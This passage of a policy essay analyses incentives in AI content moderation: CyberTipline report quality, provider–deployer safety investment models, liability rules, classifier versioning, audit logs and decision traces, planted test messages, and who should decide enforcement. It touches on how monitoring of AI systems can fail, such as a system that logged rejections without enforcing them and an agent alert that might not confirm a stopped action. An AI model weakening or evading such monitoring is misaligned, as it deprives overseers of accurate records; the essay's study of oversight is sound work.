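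The people who receive the reports describe the effects Takáts would expect. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* (2024) found that the CyberTipline leads to the rescue of children and the arrest of abusers, but that many platforms send low-quality reports. The researchers interviewed 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police agencies and civil society groups. They wrote in Lawfare that officers spend time on reports they later wish they had set aside, and overlook others that might have led to a child still being abused. According to Techdirt's summary of the study, an estimated 5% to 7.6% of reports lead to an arrest in the United States. The other reports aren't necessarily false, since many concern people abroad.

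In an extreme case, Amazon checked images and videos from the public web against known abuse material during 2025, before using them to train AI models, and reported every match. Amazon said it had deliberately chosen an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon (2026) said it had made 1,098,047 of these reports. When its staff finally checked them, they confirmed 4,376, about one in 250, and Amazon withdrew the rest.

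The police could not use any of the 1.1 million reports as received, because none identified a suspect or a location. The reports also distorted the national statistics. In January, the news was that AI-related reports had risen at least fifteen-fold in a year, from 67,000 to more than a million. NCMEC later gave a figure of more than 400,000, roughly what remains after subtracting Amazon's reports, so the real increase was still about sixfold.

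Amazon was more careful with its photo storage service, where people verify the matches. It reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts on that service in 2025. A plausible reason for the difference is that a false report about stored photographs accuses a paying customer, while a false report about an image from the web has no consequence for Amazon beyond the work of filing it. Amazon could have checked the web images too, since it later went back and did so.

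### Too many reports, or too little in them

Takáts's model explains Amazon's false positives fairly well. It doesn't explain why companies leave useful details out of genuine reports, because the banks in the model can't include such details, while companies that report to the CyberTipline often can.

More than 90% of the reports that X.AI filed in 2025 were at first unusable because they contained too little information about the user. After NCMEC complained to X.AI's staff and then to its affiliate X Corp, X.AI resubmitted all the old reports with more detail. At the dating app Grindr, the share of reports that included any location fell from 35% in 2024 to 4% in 2025. TikTok routinely reported content that had nothing to do with child abuse, and told NCMEC that it had "other high-priority items" and couldn't say when it would fix the problem.

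The law gives these companies a reason to file reports, but little reason to make them useful. Lower fines would therefore address only part of the problem, because they might reduce the number of reports without making them more complete. If a company has the suspect's location and leaves it out, the police need a fuller report from it.

A company that files many reports can also fail to escalate the most urgent cases. Meta filed nearly 11 million reports in 2025, but NCMEC found 11 occasions when Meta had failed to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts.

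NCMEC labels a report "informational" if it contains too little information for the police to act on, or if it concerns images that many people have already reported. Informational reports made up about 37% of the total in 2021, 51% in 2022, 50% in 2023 and 22% in 2024, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*, which warns that better reports explain only part of the fall. In 2025, more than 10% of the reports from companies still lacked enough information to establish where the offence had happened. Testing Takáts's main prediction would require data on whether convictions or rescues fall as reports rise, which these figures don't provide.

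Separating provider from deployer can produce incomplete reports even when nobody is careless. If OpenAI found signs of abuse in the homework app's traffic, it wouldn't know the user's name, and the homework company might not have seen the pattern that worried OpenAI. A useful report would need information from both companies, and each might reasonably think it had done its share by passing on what it had.

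### When one company's effort replaces the other's

Requiring a deployer to meet a safety standard can lead its provider to do less to make the product safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses this in a game between two companies. The provider first raises the product's safety from zero to x, and the deployer then raises it to y. A safer product earns more, and the companies share the revenue in proportions agreed beforehand.

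If δ is the provider's share, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the costs of the provider and the deployer, then

provider's profit = δry − c₀x²

deployer's profit = (1 − δ)ry − c₁(y − x)²

The squares mean that each further step in safety costs a company more than its previous one.

Suppose the companies share revenue equally, r = 2, and both cost coefficients are 0.5. Each company then receives 1 for every unit of final safety. Each adds safety until the next small step would cost it more than it earns, which happens after one unit. The provider therefore raises safety to 1, and the deployer raises it from 1 to 2. Each receives 2 in revenue and spends 0.5, for a profit of 1.5.

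Now suppose a regulator requires the deployer's product, which already reaches a safety level of 2, to reach at least 1.8. The provider can anticipate the rule and invest nothing, leaving the deployer to raise safety from 0 to 1.8 alone at a cost of 0.5 × 1.8², or 1.62. The deployer still makes 0.18, so it stays in business. The provider collects 1.8 without spending anything, more than the 1.5 it made before. Safety has fallen from 2 to 1.8, and the deployer has lost nearly all its profit.

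In this example, any floor between 1.5 and 2 has the same effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies receive some of the revenue, a floor on the deployer alone can backfire if it is slightly below the level the companies would have reached without it. The range of harmful floors is wider when the provider's share of the revenue is larger. In a simulation with three deployers that also included product performance, a safety floor on the deployers made two of the three products less safe.

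Stricter rules can work better, especially if they bind both companies. With the same numbers, suppose the provider must reach 1.2 and the finished product 2.4. Each company then adds 1.2 units and earns 2.4 − 0.72, or 1.68, so both make more money than they did without regulation and the product is safer. The law lets each company rely on the other to invest, which a promise couldn't do, because once the provider had invested its 1.2, the deployer would have made more by adding only 1.

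The result depends on the strong assumptions that the deployer can make up for whatever the provider leaves undone and that the revenue shares don't change when the provider does less. A real deployer might demand a discount or switch suppliers.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, replied in October with a model of one provider and several competing deployers, such as travel agencies with chatbots. In the model, extra training data makes accidents less likely. The provider invests in this data first and then bargains with each deployer over the price of access. The deployers may add their own training before they compete for customers.

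Tsoy finds no backfiring in this model. Minimum safety requirements for either side increase investment, although strict ones reduce profits and could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy says the results differ because Laufer and colleagues simplify costs and do not model competition or bargaining directly. The timing of the bargaining probably matters too, since a provider that has neglected safety has a less valuable product to sell when it negotiates the fee.

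Tsoy still finds that the provider may invest too little, because its work improves the deployers' products but bargaining gives it only part of the gain. Competition has the opposite effect on deployers, who generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. That may still be too little to protect the public, because the model counts only the accident costs that deployers bear, such as lost reputation and fines. It omits the harm to a tormented classmate who never complains, as well as catastrophic risks.

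No one has compared either model with what real AI companies spend, so choosing between them depends on which assumptions seem more realistic. Tsoy's are closer to the homework company's situation, because education companies compete for schools and prices can change. Both models conclude that a provider that receives only part of the benefit of its safety work has a reason to do too little of it, and that is probably the safest conclusion to draw.

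### Detection needs somebody to respond

In both models, the provider's safety work makes the product safer even if the deployer adds none. This is true of training an AI model not to give dangerous advice, but a detection score protects people only if someone acts on it.

Suppose OpenAI's classifier catches 90% of messages from pupils in trouble and the homework company responds to 10% of the flags. Then 9% of those messages get a response. Improving the classifier until it catches 99% would raise that to 9.9%. If the company responded to half its flags, the figure would be 45% with the existing classifier. When deployers ignore flags, a provider has little reason to improve its classifier.

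A rule requiring deployers to respond to flags might therefore encourage better detection. The homework company would have to pay someone to check every alert, so it would care much more about false alarms and might switch to a provider that produced fewer. In Laufer and colleagues' game, by contrast, forcing the deployer to do more makes it easier to leave out the provider's contribution.

This argument is limited because a deployer can partly make up for poor detection by hiring moderators or buying a second classifier, and the provider may then leave the work to the deployer. If switching providers is difficult, the provider can keep sending bad flags while the deployer pays for the extra staff. Money spent on detection is also easier to waste than either model allows. In both models, more investment by the provider never makes the product less safe, but Amazon's additional reporting gave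 NCMEC a million more reports to sort.

### Using bans to change the deployer's threshold

Providers can already cut off a deployer whose users keep breaking their rules. On the message board in the first example, the company ignored 45 of the 50 units of harm from each missed threat. If access to the model is worth 10,000 units to the company, and each miss raises the chance of losing that access by 0.45 percentage points, then each miss adds an expected loss of 45. This lowers the company's threshold from 0.67 to 0.17 without a court or regulator.

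Only luck would produce that figure. If access is worth 100,000 and everything else is the same, each miss costs the company another 450 and its threshold for removing a post falls to about 2%. The company would then remove nearly anything that looked slightly threatening. A ban imposed only for misses has the same defect as Takáts's fines, because nobody penalises the company for blocking harmless posts.

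The threat of a ban also affects deployers unevenly. A small company that has built everything on one model has more to fear than one that can switch providers in an afternoon. The provider loses income when it bans a customer, so it may be slower to act against a large one. A ban also cuts off pupils who did nothing wrong. Safety identifiers avoid that, but they weaken the threat because the deployer no longer risks its whole business over one person's conduct.

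Bans would do very little for our pupil. Providers ban people who try to misuse a model, and a message about not wanting to be here isn't misuse. The homework company could ignore every self-harm score and probably keep its access to the model. A provider could make a working response to those scores a condition of access for apps aimed at children, but it would then need a way to check whether the response existed.

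### Shared liability can leave both sides with too little reason to act

The law could charge the company for the 45 units of harm it now ignores. If courts detected every miss, a penalty of 45 per miss would move the threshold to 0.17. If they detected only one in ten, the penalty would have to be 450 for the same effect.

Splitting the payment between the two companies weakens the effect. If the provider and the deployer each pay half of the 45, a miss costs the deployer 5 + 22.5, and its threshold is 10/(10 + 27.5), or about 0.27. That is much better than 0.67, but the deployer still ignores some of the harm. The companies in Laufer and colleagues' game have the same problem, since each bears the full cost of its own effort but receives half the reward.

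A rule based on fault can avoid this. Suppose the deployer pays the full 45 if it ignored a flag above 0.17, and nothing if it acted on all such flags. Its cheapest option is then to act on them. The provider could likewise pay in full if its classifier performed worse than it had claimed. But if both companies meet their legal duties and somebody is still hurt, neither has to pay. Injured people do better in that case under rules that allow claims without fault, such as Europe's new product liability directive.

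Making the provider liable may also change less than it appears to. Tsoy finds broadly similar results when the provider pays for accidents, presumably because the companies can shift the cost to each other through the access fee.

Liability should also cover flags that the deployer could easily have had. Otherwise, a company benefits from not asking for them. In the earlier example, the homework company paid 500 without scores and 1,000 with them. If the court also charged companies that had turned down free scores the same 20 for each miss, the homework company would pay 2,500 without them. Using the scores would then be cheaper, even for a company that couldn't read every flag.

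### Paying for flags that turn out to be right

Takáts's most unusual proposal is to charge banks for each report. In the invented example, raising the cost of a report from 1 to 3 would raise the fine at which the bank starts reporting everything from about 4,100 to about 12,300. The government could then use a fairly high fine without receiving many useless reports. It could return the money to the banks as a group, so that the industry wouldn't lose money overall but each bank would still pay for every report it added. Takáts also suggests a period without fines for banks that have reported well.

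A deployer could write something similar into its contract with a provider. The homework company wants to email a teacher when the chance p that a pupil is in trouble exceeds 5%. Suppose it pays the provider 19 for every correct flag and deducts 1 for every wrong one. The provider then gains from sending a flag only if 19p is more than 1 − p, which means p has to exceed 1/20, or 5%, the same threshold as the company's.

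OpenAI's moderation service is free, so OpenAI earns nothing directly from making its scores more accurate. Paying the provider for correct flags would change that, but someone would have to decide which flags were correct. The homework company could save money by calling correct flags false, and the provider couldn't check without reading pupils' messages. A neutral reviewer could judge a random sample, but a small company might not want to pay for the review.

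A charge for false flags could also lead detectors to stop looking. Takáts's banks must monitor their customers or face fines. Companies that report to the CyberTipline have no general duty to search, so if they had to pay a fee for each false report, they could save money by searching less. Charges are therefore safer where detection is compulsory, while a reward for good reports makes more sense where it is voluntary.

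Publicity may take fewer resources than either. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), NCMEC named companies with poor reports, Grassley wrote to eight of them in April 2026, and NCMEC told him in August that all eight had significantly improved. Amazon now has people check matches from the web before it reports them, and it includes the source address. Grindr has resent about 7,000 old reports with locations and promised to do the same for about 54,000 more.

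Grassley's office had an interest in calling this a success, and its summary lists the changes without measuring how many more reports the police can now use. Some of the improvement probably began earlier, since NCMEC noticed better reports from Amazon, Grindr and X.AI in the first months of the year. But most of the fixes were simple, and the companies made them once a recipient of the reports complained publicly. There is no equivalent of NCMEC for moderation scores, so if a provider's self-harm flags were 99% false, each school would see only its own false alarms and might assume the problem was local.

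## Can an outsider check what was flagged and what was done about it?

A school that suspects most of its alerts are false, or that the homework app is ignoring pupils in trouble, could hire an auditor to find out. For each decision, the auditor would want to see the message, its score, the classifier version, the threshold that day, what the app did and when, and how any appeal ended. Neither the homework company nor its provider has all of this information.

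| What the auditor needs | What the homework company has | What OpenAI has |
|---|---|---|
| Message and reply | Its chat history, if it keeps one | A copy for up to 30 days, but none from the separate moderation service |
| Score | Only scores it requested and saved | Possibly classifier results in its 30-day logs |
| Classifier version | The name it requested, which stays the same when the model changes | Presumably an internal record of changes |
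| Threshold | Its own rule, if it keeps old versions | The cut-off behind each true-or-false flag |
| Action and time | What the app did | What OpenAI did, such as holding back a reply |
| User | The pupil's account | A code, if the company sends one |
| Appeal | The pupil's complaint | Any appeal from the company |

OpenAI normally keeps logs of requests to its language models for up to 30 days to look for abuse. It keeps nothing from requests to its separate moderation service, so only the deployer using that service has a record of the scores. OpenAI suggests using the scores for audit trails, but the deployer can delete them.

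Google Cloud gives customers a fairly detailed record when an adjustable filter blocks a reply. Its sample record shows probability and severity scores for each of four harms and marks the harm that caused the block. But it doesn't include the threshold or the reply, so an auditor could confirm only that the filter had acted.

### One withheld answer

Suppose a pupil asks the app how Romeo's poison would have worked and gets an apology instead of an answer. She complains, and the homework company tells her that its AI provider blocked the answer. She can't tell from the apology whether that is true. The company's own software may have withheld the reply because it scored too high for self-harm instructions or because the moderation check returned an error. The model may also have written the apology itself.

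The company's log might show that at 16:12 the reply scored 0.57, the threshold was 0.5 and the app withheld the reply. That would contradict what the company told her, but the auditor can't rely on the log alone, because the company could have made a mistake or edited it after she complained.

OpenAI gives each request and each response its own ID. If the company saved those IDs, OpenAI can look for the request in its logs and check whether it held the reply back, as the company told the pupil, or sent a complete reply that the company's software then withheld.

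OpenAI and the company could use the safety identifier to check whether this was a one-off. OpenAI could find the pupil's other recent requests, and the company could match the identifier to her account. If 12 classmates had answers withheld on the same afternoon, the most likely explanation is that the class was studying the play.

The deployer needs to save the request codes itself. OpenAI's alerts about AI agents, for example, include the request and response codes but not the end user's code. A deployer that hasn't recorded which user made each request may not be able to tell whom an alert concerns. The alerts also leave out the score, the threshold and the classifier version. One field shows whether OpenAI registered a block, but OpenAI warns that this doesn't confirm that the response stopped. The auditor would still have to ask the deployer whether the agent had deleted the files.

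The logs also have to be compared quickly, because OpenAI's copy of the exchange will probably be gone if the pupil's complaint takes five weeks to arrive. A provider could avoid this problem by digitally signing each score, along with the time and the classifier version. The deployer would store the signed record and couldn't change it without invalidating the signature. There appears to be no published trial of a provider and a deployer pairing their logs in either way, so nobody knows how often the records would match.

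### Which version made the decision?

In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to request its moderation model as "omni-moderation-latest", and it keeps that name when it upgrades the model. An auditor who finds the name in a log therefore has to use the date to work out which version it referred to.

Google, by contrast, ties each version of its adjustable filter to a model release, so an auditor who knows which Gemini model a customer used also knows which filter version it used. But the customer doesn't get updates for new slang or fixes for the filter's mistakes until it moves to a newer model.

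Customers can find it hard to learn whether a filter has changed. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Lee (2026) described two requests for news, one about IT and the other about Yemen. Microsoft's filter had rated both highly violent and blocked them, but now it rated them low and let them through. Lee, who works at LG Electronics, had not changed the settings, and asked whether Microsoft had changed the classifier and whether customers could see a history of changes. A Microsoft moderator replied with settings that would block the prompts and noted that the customer considered the case resolved, but didn't say whether the classifier had changed. The new ratings were probably better, since asking for IT news isn't violent, but anybody reviewing an old block would need to know when the ratings changed.

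### How Perspective's past became uncheckable

Jigsaw retrained Perspective, a widely used classifier, without publishing a list of changes or letting users call an older version. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on about 100,000 sentence openings, which researchers use as prompts to test whether a language model will continue them with something abusive. Perspective first scored the prompts before September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023. The number scoring above 0.5, the cut-off for "toxic", fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% reduction, though those two counts give 46%. Only 232 prompts went from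 non-toxic to toxic.

Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one that began by describing arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores rose sharply for some sentences with swear words inside longer words, in one case from 0.11 to 0.89.

Better scores can still mislead an auditor. Suppose a newspaper with a threshold of 0.8 held back the football comment in 2020. An auditor who rescored the comment in 2023 would get 0.01 and might wrongly conclude that the newspaper had ignored its own rule. A newspaper that had published the comment with the buried swear word would seem to have ignored a warning, although it had not received one.

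The changes also affected comparisons between AI models. HELM, a public benchmark, ranked 37 language models partly by how much of their output Perspective rated as toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same output in April 2023, less than six months after HELM's release, the figures changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved up or down the ranking. Some of the changes in score were small. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place because its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The researchers worked at Cohere, which makes several of the ranked models, but the rescoring hardly affected the top of the ranking, where Cohere's models were.

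Users had little chance of noticing these changes as they happened. Jigsaw had a mailing list for announcements, but told subscribers that it couldn't notify them of every update. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the largest changes they saw.

Even a score saved at the time is hard to interpret. Because Jigsaw scaled the scores to an even split of toxic and non-toxic comments, an auditor needs to know what share of the newspaper's comments are toxic to work out how likely a given comment was to be toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective read only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its published documentation. A long comment with a threat in its last paragraph could therefore have received a low score.

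Soon nobody will be able to rescore comments with Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 public datasets, and asked Jigsaw to release the models themselves. Their archive will help researchers compare future classifiers with Perspective, but it won't help a reader find out why a newspaper held back a comment in 2019 unless the newspaper saved the score.

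### Checking records that nobody wants to keep

A complete audit record for the homework app would include some of the most private things its pupils have written. Deleting those messages protects the pupils from leaks and curious staff, but it also shields the company's decisions from scrutiny.

Some businesses don't want their provider to keep anything. OpenAI offers approved customers *zero data retention*, under which it doesn't store their prompts or replies after processing a request. In return, these customers take responsibility for making sure their users follow OpenAI's rules. OpenAI still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse. To investigate severe risks, it can also withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers, after telling those customers in writing.

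A provider that doesn't store messages finds it harder to spot harm that develops over several conversations. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its existing checks for zero-retention customers look at each interaction separately. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic dealt with the problem by requiring business customers to let it keep data for 30 days if they wanted to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

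Both companies now have a compromise in which the customer stores the data and the provider's software scans it. In OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity. The customer can investigate and, if it wants to appeal, choose which messages to show OpenAI. Anthropic's version is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes customer-owned storage, customer-managed encryption keys and fully automated review as separate options. Anthropic is introducing it in phases. In the meantime, eligible customers can use its newest Fable models without data retention in internal business applications, which presumably don't include an app for pupils.

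These schemes are good for privacy and should help a customer that OpenAI or Anthropic has wrongly accused, because the customer can produce the messages. They are less helpful to an auditor who suspects the customer, because the customer holds the evidence and decides whether to share it. According to The Stack, Anthropic's customers can set their own retention policies, so the messages may be deleted before anyone asks for them. Neither scheme has been running long enough to show how this works in a real dispute.

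The homework company could reduce the conflict by keeping different records for different lengths of time. It might delete messages after 90 days, which gives pupils time to complain, but keep the scores, thresholds, versions and actions for two years. It could also keep a hash of each message, so that if a pupil later produced her own copy, the auditor could hash it and confirm that it was the text the classifier had scored.

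A hash has limits. Changing a single comma in the message produces a different hash, and someone who suspects what a short message said can test guesses until one matches, unless the calculation includes a secret key. If nobody still has the message, the auditor can't tell from the hash whether the pupil was in trouble or quoting Juliet.

### Recording each step

An auditor who has the right records still needs to see how the system got from the message to the action. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) tested a format for this, which they call a *decision trace*. Their system adds four decisions around a small language model: whether to accept a request, how to handle it, whether there is enough evidence to ground an answer, and whether to release the answer. At each step, it records the rule or threshold it applied, the evidence it used and the outcome, with a time and a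 request code.

It records these details for both the requests that pass and those it blocks. This matters for the homework app because a pupil the classifier missed would appear only among the requests that passed.

In a test of 600 scenarios, the system handled 498 correctly. For the other 102, the traces preserved the intermediate decisions, so a reader could look for the first error. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether human auditors could find it or how long that would take. Their system also ran in one place, whereas a trace for the homework app would have to combine records from two companies.

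In another of their experiments, the system could record its decisions to reject requests but could not act on them. The share of harmful requests it stopped fell from 81.5% to 54.0%, so nearly half got through. An auditor who read only the logged rejections would have thought the two versions equally safe. The homework app's log should therefore record both what the software decided to show the pupil and what she saw.

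### Public reasons for removing a post

The EU's Digital Services Act already produces public records of moderation on a very large scale. A company that removes or restricts a user's post must normally give the user a *statement of reasons*, which covers the facts and the rule behind the decision, any use of automated tools, and how to challenge it. All but the smallest online platforms must also send these statements to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023.

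The database now holds billions of statements, which outsiders can use to compare how often platforms say they rely on automation and which rules they enforce most. But the statements don't include the post itself, and platforms don't have to give a score, a threshold or a classifier version, so outsiders can't check whether a particular decision was right.

The larger gap is that a platform files a statement only when it restricts something. The database therefore can't show how many flags platforms ignored, and it wouldn't cover a homework app that failed to respond to a private message.

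### Planting messages to see who responds

An auditor can get around many of these problems by sending a message whose correct handling is already known. The school could create an account for an invented pupil and use it to send a message saying she doesn't see the point of being here any more. It could then check whether the app showed a helpline number, whether a teacher got an alert, and whether anybody opened it. This tests everything from the classifier to the teacher's inbox without anybody having to read a real child's messages.

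The economist David Rahman showed how tests like this can keep a monitor honest. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) considers a monitor whose work takes effort and whose observations nobody else can see. An earlier version (Rahman, 2009) explains the idea with a restaurant. Ann hires Bob to count the till each night and report whether it matches the bills. Sometimes she secretly takes money out. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports a match. Bob has to count the till to know which report will earn his wage.

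If Ann rarely takes money, though, Bob could report a match every night and nearly always get paid. A second example in the paper prevents this by paying more for the rarer answer. Suppose Ann takes money on one night in 20. She could pay Bob 20 for correctly reporting a mismatch and about 1.05 for correctly reporting a match. If he never counts and always gives the same answer, he averages 1 a night, whichever answer he chooses. If he counts, he averages 2, so counting is worthwhile as long as the effort costs him less than 1.

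A teacher reading alerts is in much the same position as Bob. If only one alert in 23 is real, a teacher who dismisses them all unread is right 22 times out of 23. A reviewer's contract could follow Rahman's rule by giving much more weight to responding correctly to the rare test message than to dismissing a false alarm.

Rahman also considers who monitors the monitor. Payments can discourage shortcuts that change the pattern of reports, and a monitor whose shortcuts don't change it is still catching what the job requires. Under standard conditions, the chain of monitors therefore doesn't have to go on forever. But the argument assumes a disinterested go-between who gives secret instructions and makes sure the payments follow. The homework company isn't disinterested, and it could choose easy tests and then announce that it had passed. The school, or someone it hires, would be a better go-between.

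Planted tests are common in other fields. Rahman mentions covert tests of airport screeners, and police sending young decoys into bars to see whether staff check their age, but doesn't report the results. Closer to AI services, Shukla and colleagues tested a filter by using bots to post messages on Twitch, and found that it missed most of the hateful ones. No one appears to have published results from tests of whether the people who handle an AI deployer's alerts respond to them.

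If the app and its staff mishandle one message in ten, 29 tests have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure. If they mishandle one in a hundred, the same chance requires about 300 tests. A single school could manage 29 over a year, but 300 invented crises would take up a lot of staff time and might delay help for a real pupil. Schools that use the same app would do better to share the testing.

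The invented pupil also has to be believable. An account with no homework in it would soon stand out, and staff who recognised it as a test would respond perfectly. Her emergency contact should be a member of the audit team, so that nobody frightens a real parent. The auditor should not test the provider's bans this way without permission, because a convincing series of questions about nerve agents could get the whole app cut off.

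## When does leaving enforcement to deployers make people safer?

An audit can show that the homework company ignored a flag, but not whether the company should have been the one to decide how to respond. The provider could instead decide for every deployer, or a government could tell the provider what to decide. Neither arrangement is always safer than leaving the decision to the deployer.

### Two claims to the final decision

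Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spent much of 2026 arguing for controls close to the model. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that biology is the area of misuse by individuals that worries him most. Hardly anyone has both a virologist's training and a wish to kill strangers, but a capable model could supply the training. Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that its models might already double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas, so it began running a classifier that blocks text related to biological weapons. Its customers could not have discovered this risk first. A provider also receives traffic from all its customers, so it may recognise a pattern that none of them could see alone.

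By June, Amodei wanted binding rules. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares powerful models to aircraft and proposes that independent testers examine them for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three). The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

The June essay only partly supports "frontier-provider sovereignty", the view that whoever makes the most capable models should have special authority over them, though Wang treats it as the clearest statement of that view. Amodei wants providers to build the safeguards but would give the government the power to block a release. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), again treats misuse as dependent on developers' safeguards, but it also warns against trusting big tech to regulate itself, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic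 CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

Wang's principle, that whoever bears the consequences should decide, works best for ordinary business decisions. If an AI agent is about to send documents to an outside law firm, the provider can refuse obviously dangerous transfers, but it can't tell whether the firm is on the approved list or whether anyone has authorised the transfer.

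Wang would let providers withhold the most dangerous capabilities and, because deployers vary in skill and care, set minimum safeguards for all of them. Where an action involves both a dangerous capability and a risk to the business, Wang wants control at both the provider and deployer levels. Wang also acknowledges a possible bias towards the paper's recommended method for governing agents' actions.

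The two positions are closer than their labels suggest, because both would have AI providers handle the most catastrophic misuse. But Amodei's legislative proposals mostly concern whole models, and Wang's examples concern businesses, so neither settles who should decide what to do about our pupil's message or a threat on a message board.

### When services need different rules

Economists have long studied a similar question about governments. In 1972, Wallace Oates published what he called the decentralization theorem. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (Koethenbuerger, 2007) states that, under this theorem, local authorities should make decisions when centralising saves no money and one region's choices don't affect another's.

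Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, argues that a central agency doesn't know what people in each place want and, even if it did, would face political pressure to treat every place alike. An AI provider similarly doesn't know what each deployer wants, and it probably faces some pressure to treat deployers alike, since those under stricter rules would want to know why.

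Suppose a school message board and a forum for crime novelists each receive 1,000 posts a year that describe an attack on a named person. On both sites, 30% of these posts are real threats and the rest are fiction, and the classifier can't tell them apart. For the school, wrongly blocking a post does 1 unit of harm and missing a threat does 9. For the forum, wrongly blocking a post does 4 units of harm, because members come there to share drafts, and missing a threat does 1.

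| Rule | School board | Novelists' forum | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block everything | 700 | 2,800 | 3,500 |
| Allow everything | 2,700 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Each service chooses | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Letting each service decide leads to much less expected harm from mistakes than either uniform rule. When the harm of acting wrongly is weighed against the harm of missing a threat, the school should act on a post with at least a 10% chance of being a threat, and the forum should act at 80%. At 30%, the school would therefore act and the forum would not. At 5% neither would act, and at 90% both would, so a single rule would work just as well. Local choice therefore makes people safer only when services have good reason to treat the same content differently.

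Koethenbuerger points out that the theorem assumes a uniform central policy. A provider that offered one setting for schools and another for fiction writers could also reduce the total to 1,000 if it knew which customers belonged to each group.

### When the harm leaves the service

The people named in the posts may not use either site. Let *e* be the harm that each missed threat does to outsiders. Local choice lets through 300 threats, all on the novelists' forum, so its total cost is

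1,000 + 300e.

Blocking everywhere still costs 3,500, because it lets no threats through. It becomes the better rule once *e* exceeds 2,500/300, or about 8.3.

The forum would make the same choice itself if it had to pay for the harm to outsiders. Blocking costs it 2,800, and allowing everything would then cost it 300(1 + *e*), which is more when *e* exceeds 8.3. Large spillovers are therefore a reason either to take the decision away from the deployer or to make it pay for the harm. If it pays, the decision can still draw on its local knowledge, but this works only if courts can trace the harm and the deployer can afford the damages.

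In Koethenbuerger's model, where regions benefit from each other's public spending, a small increase in these spillovers can make local choice more attractive. But once central policy becomes the better option, it stays better as spillovers grow.

Blocking people on one service may also send them to another. Suppose half the threats that the school board blocks reappear on the novelists' forum. The forum now lets through 450 threats, and local choice costs

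700 + 450(1 + e).

Blocking everywhere is now safer once *e* exceeds about 5.2. If all the blocked threats reappeared, that threshold would fall to about 3.7. The school's records would look as good as before, because they don't include threats posted elsewhere.

The figure of one half is invented, and real figures for AI services are hard to find. The share probably varies a lot, because someone determined to frighten a particular person will look for another site, while a pupil who wrote something cruel in a temper may not.

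Governments face a similar problem. Oates cites a study which found that how much American states paid in welfare influenced where recipients moved, and that states paid less as a result. A lenient forum might likewise tighten its rules when unwelcome newcomers arrive, unless it makes money from them.

If deployers attract customers by being lenient, competition could also lower standards everywhere. Oates found little evidence that this happens among governments. When the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities to the states in the 1980s, researchers found no fall in spending on pollution control or in environmental quality, and some evidence of improvement. This is mildly encouraging, but a forum's members may have less reason to demand strict enforcement than voters who breathe their own state's air, because the members may never meet the people whom other members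 threaten.

### What the deployer knows and what it wants

A deployer usually knows its users better than the provider does, but it may want laxer rules than would be best for those users. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, studied this problem for a manager with a better-informed subordinate. The manager can ask for the subordinate's information and then decide, or hand over the decision. Handing it over is better unless their aims conflict too much relative to the manager's uncertainty.

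An example helps explain why asking is worse. Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 30, and the right level for the homework app is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 20. The company knows the right level but prefers to be 1 point more lenient. The loss from any other level is the square of its distance from the right one.

If the company decides, it is always 1 point off, at a cost of 1. If the provider decides without asking, its best choice is 15, and the average cost is about 8.3. If it asks, the company has a reason to understate the right level, and the provider knows this. The provider can then believe only a very rough answer, such as whether the right level is above or below 17. It would choose 18.5 or 13.5 accordingly, for an average cost of about 3.1. (The dividing line is 17 because a company whose right level is 17 wants 16, which is equally far from both.)

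If the company wanted to be 3 points more lenient, letting it decide would result in a loss of 9. The provider would do better to choose 15 without asking.

In Dessein's model, decisions are judged by the manager's aims, but a provider has its own biases. If fear of bad press made the provider 2 points too strict, it would choose 17, and the average loss would rise to 12.3. A biased deployer may still be better than a biased provider that also lacks the facts.

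*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) analyses the same trade-off when the decision starts with an algorithm's score. Suppose the score gives a 10% chance that our pupil is in trouble. The provider would alert an adult above 5%, and the company only above 20%. But the company can find out what her class is reading. If her message fits the play, the chance falls to 2%, and if it doesn't, the chance rises to 30%. In both cases the provider would agree with the company's decision, so the provider should leave the decision to the company.

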